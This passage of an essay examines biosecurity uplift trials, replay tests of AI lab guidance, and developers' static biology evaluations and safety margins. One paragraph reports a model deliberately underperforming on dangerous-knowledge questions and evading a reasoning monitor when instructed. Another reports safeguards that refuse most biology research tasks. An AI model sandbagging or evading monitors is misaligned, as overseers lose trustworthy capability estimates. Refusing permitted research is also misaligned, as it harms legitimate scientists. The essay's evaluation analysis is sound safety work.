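Completion time is worth recording even when speed doesn't matter. A pass or fail gives little information about a person, and a time in seconds also distinguishes between people who both passed. This is partly why Kumar and colleagues could find an effect in their ultrasound trial with only 19 doctors in each group.

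### The cost in people

Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they assume. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is about:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A trial needs about 93 people per group to distinguish a 30% success rate from 50%, and about 435 per group to distinguish 5% from 10%.

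A trial with eight groups needs 744 people at 93 per group, nearly five times as many as took part in the Active Site trial, or 3,480 at 435 per group. The organisers can recruit far fewer people if they name one main comparison in advance. Comparing live AI with chat when both groups have a sound plan, for example, takes 186 people at the higher success rates. Showing that live AI helps more with a sound plan than with a flawed one takes more people, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own uncertainty. If the gap between those differences is as large as the effect in the main comparison, the trial needs about twice as many people per group. If the gap is half as large, it needs about eight times as many.

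The expense is less daunting than it looks. A short dye series takes hours, while the Active Site trial took eight weeks. According to METR's account, most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are there. It is harder to find skilled staff who can teach novices to use each new model well and go through hundreds of pages of conversation to find the bad advice.

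### Advice from Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues used their pilot to work out what makes a good task for such a study. They put safety first. No likely mistake should create a hazard, even by combining materials that are harmless separately, and someone should watch the participants throughout. A dye series is easily safe enough.

Next, they want a task that very few people can finish without AI, because a trial can't detect uplift if the comparison group succeeds anyway. Their own task didn't meet this standard, since most people with only the internet eventually finished it, though with some help from experts. They suspect that finding an ideal task would take a huge number of trial runs, so they suggest making an ordinary task harder with a time limit, missing materials or mislabelled samples. For the dye series, the organisers might allow one hour and a single attempt.

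A harder task allows a smaller trial only if many people succeed at it with AI. If 1% succeed alone and 20% succeed with AI, about 40 people per group are enough. If AI raises success only from 5% to 10%, the trial needs 435 per group. The Active Site trial had this problem because few people in either group completed the core tasks.

Their advice to split the task into segments offers some protection, because everyone attempts every segment, even after failing the one before. In the dye series, a beginner who spoils the second tube would get a correctly made one and carry on to the third. The organisers then learn how help affects the later steps even when few people would have reached them. But the fresh tube also removes the effect of the earlier mistake, so the segments can't show how many people would have finished the whole series. A trial could count anyone who fails a segment as not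 completing the series, and use the segments after that failure only to find out where the help works.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also advise choosing equipment that the people being studied would really have, which matters because the video version of ChatGPT made mistakes with particular machines. They want measurements that don't depend on an observer's opinion. An instrument reading is better than a note that someone got "a high yield", and a record of what people typed or showed the camera is better than a guess at what they were thinking.

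More controversially, they argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance at all. They think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that a detailed record of who made which mistakes is more useful than a single verdict. Their rule of thumb for group size is one divided by the chance that the person they are worried about would give up after a failure. For a very determined person with a 1% chance of giving up, the group would need at least 100 people, enough to notice uplift that occurs about 1% of the time.

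That is a little optimistic. If each participant has a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and reaching a 95% chance takes about 300 people. A single success also wouldn't show whether the AI was responsible. A detailed record is better for learning how help works, and that kind of observation revealed the red-button problem. But watching one group closely can't establish that live AI beats chat, because that requires a comparison between groups.

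### Testing new models on old recordings

A trial takes months, and its results apply only to the models used in it. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore propose running one or more large studies, perhaps through a consortium, to find the moments when the AI helps, then turning those moments into a test made of video, speech and text. Evaluators could then give every new model the same test.

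In the dye series, a recording might show a beginner pressing the plunger too far. The evaluator plays it to the model at normal speed and notes whether the model gives a warning, whether the warning names the right mistake and whether it comes before the extra dye reaches the next tube. The evaluator also measures the false-alarm rate over long stretches of correct work. Recordings should continue past the first error, and some should contain no errors, so that the model can't do well by guessing when a mistake is due.

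A replay can't show how a worker would react to the guidance, because the beginner in the recording carries on whatever the model outputs. If the output is a warning to stop because they've drawn too much, nobody can tell whether they would have understood it, ignored it, or panicked and dropped the tube. The model also can't get them to hold the tip up to the camera. A replay can therefore measure the shares of errors caught and false alarms raised, but measuring the share of errors repaired and the harm done by false alarms requires a trial with people.

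How beginners respond to the guidance, which a replay does not measure, can matter a great deal. In the earlier 20-step example, a beginner with a sound plan succeeds 36% of the time alone. Suppose that in a replay, a new model catches 70% of errors and raises false alarms on 3% of correct steps. If beginners repair 90% of the errors it catches, and one false alarm in five causes a new error, success rises to 61%. If the model's explanations are poor and beginners repair only half of the caught errors, success rises only to 46%, although the replay score is the same.

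Recordings also become less representative as models improve. People guided by a 2025 model got into situations that a better model might have avoided, and a better model will lead people into new ones. A simulated beginner could respond to the newer model, but might do much better than a real beginner, as the simulated patients did compared with real people in the study by Bean and colleagues. Replays are therefore most useful for comparing models between trials, and each new trial can be used to check whether the ranking still holds at the bench.

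### What developers do now

In late 2026 developers' published biology tests mostly look quite different from this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists four question sets for its "High" threshold, the one about helping novices. OpenAI compares each score with a threshold based on experts' answers:

| Question set | Format | Threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
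| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions, some with a picture | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 108 short answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short answers | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

All four tests are static. TroubleshootingBench comes closest to live help, because scientists wrote up procedures they had used themselves and then introduced realistic mistakes in carrying them out, but the model still works from a written account and cannot see the bench. OpenAI also refers to earlier uplift studies in real laboratories and says that more such studies may change its conclusion. Bench work therefore informs the rating, though apparently not through a new trial for each model.

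The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, adds a test of practical work in a simulated laboratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card as saying that the company Sequitur Research had the model run several weeks of work on harmless organisms, including recovering from experimental mistakes. The model worked alone, so the test involved no beginner. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for this test.

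Outside testers work under tight deadlines. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, gave preliminary findings four days later and delivered a final report on 13 November. That is enough time for question sets, tests of safeguards and perhaps a replay test, but hardly enough to recruit 186 beginners.

Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to help people with a basic technical background, so its newest human tests concern experts. According to thezvi's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which quotes the system card, participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario with Claude Mythos 5.2, and graders marked their written reports. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Unlike a single-answer test, the exercise captures hours of conversation with a model, but it still grades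 a document. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of the previous model, urges the company to run more evaluations with people.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers biological risks, but it is unclear whether the company's tests for these risks involve live video, speech or bench work.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) concluded that the model's voice feature didn't meaningfully increase the risks that the company tracks. GPT-4o was far weaker than today's models, so that conclusion has little bearing on what a current model with a camera could do. The closest a developer has come to testing live guidance with novices at a biology bench may be the early part of the Los Alamos pilot, for which OpenAI supplied the models.

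### Do developers leave a margin?

None of the three companies appears to have published a figure for how much live guidance adds to a static score. They take other precautions that give them some margin for error.

OpenAI describes its scores as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or further training might improve them. It also counts refusals as correct answers, which raised Astra's score on the tacit knowledge questions by 27 points (16 of 60 questions) and took it over the threshold. This adjustment allows for correct answers that a refusal may have hidden, not for live help through a camera, but it is larger than many plausible allowances for live help would be.

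Developers have also added safeguards before they had proof of danger. Anthropic did so in 2025, when it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people who have basic scientific training. OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5. Google uses a warning level below its critical one. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, quotes Google as saying that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the "alert threshold" in cybersecurity but not the critical level, and that Google was keeping its protections in place. Biology could have a similar alert level, where a score somewhat below the threshold would trigger a bench trial.

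### The case for a margin, and the case against

The best argument for a margin is that one of the two mistakes is much worse than the other. Suppose wrongly leaving a dangerous model without safeguards is 20 times as bad as wrongly restricting a harmless one. A developer should then add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If a model scores just under the threshold on a static test, which leaves out live correction, the chance that it is actually over can easily be that high.

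A model can also become more useful after its release. METR points out that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a model more helpful, and smart glasses with a stored protocol would be such a tool. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that a change to the interface alone could raise or lower the uplift. A developer that controls access to its model can tighten the safeguards when a later trial finds a problem, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. METR's proposal to rely on quick tests between trials therefore covers only releases that a developer can partly reverse, and the case for a margin is strongest for models that people can download.

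Scores might be too low because the model deliberately underperforms, which is unrelated to live help. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The developer might therefore not notice if the model underperformed without being told to, though these results don't show that it does.

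The evidence so far, however, suggests that static scores already overstate what novices achieve with a chatbot. Forecasters who could take those scores into account expected too much of the Active Site participants, and on many question sets novices with AI did worse than the models alone. Adding points for live guidance would make such a score less accurate unless the live help outweighed what novices lose by asking poor questions or rejecting good answers. It may not outweigh those losses if the assistant misses most mistakes or raises many false alarms.

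The effect of live guidance also can't be added directly to a test score. If the dye trial finds that live AI raises completion by 10 percentage points, an evaluator shouldn't necessarily add 10 points to a score on virology questions, because a point on the test and a percentage point of successful beginners measure different things. Ho and Berg make a related complaint about the existing thresholds. They argue that tests miss so many real-world complications that it is uncertain what even a top score means for risk.

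Needless restrictions also harm people. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the model, block most biology research tasks and pass them to an older model. Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 40% compared with the previous version, and says the protection is as strong as before. METR sees this as a reason to build safeguards early, since developers can use the experience to reduce mistaken refusals.

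Adding a fixed number of points to the score is hard to defend until someone has run the comparison. Widening the uncertainty around the score in both directions fits the evidence better. If a model scores just below the threshold, the possibility of live help is a good reason to test it at a bench before release, or to keep safeguards on until that test is done. A margin doesn't change the rating of a model already over the threshold, but the developer still has to make sure its safeguards work on video and speech as well as text.

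Romero-Severson and colleagues found that failure was likely where a beginner had to operate a machine with the AI's help. As a safeguard, they propose that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. A beginner who can't get the machine to run can't continue, however good the protocol is. But the same refusal would stop a student who wants to use a centrifuge for coursework, and equipment manuals are often easy to find. It seems more practical for the model to refuse help with a machine only when the rest of the session gives grounds for concern. Live guidance could make that judgment easier, since a camera shows more of what a person is doing than a typed question does.
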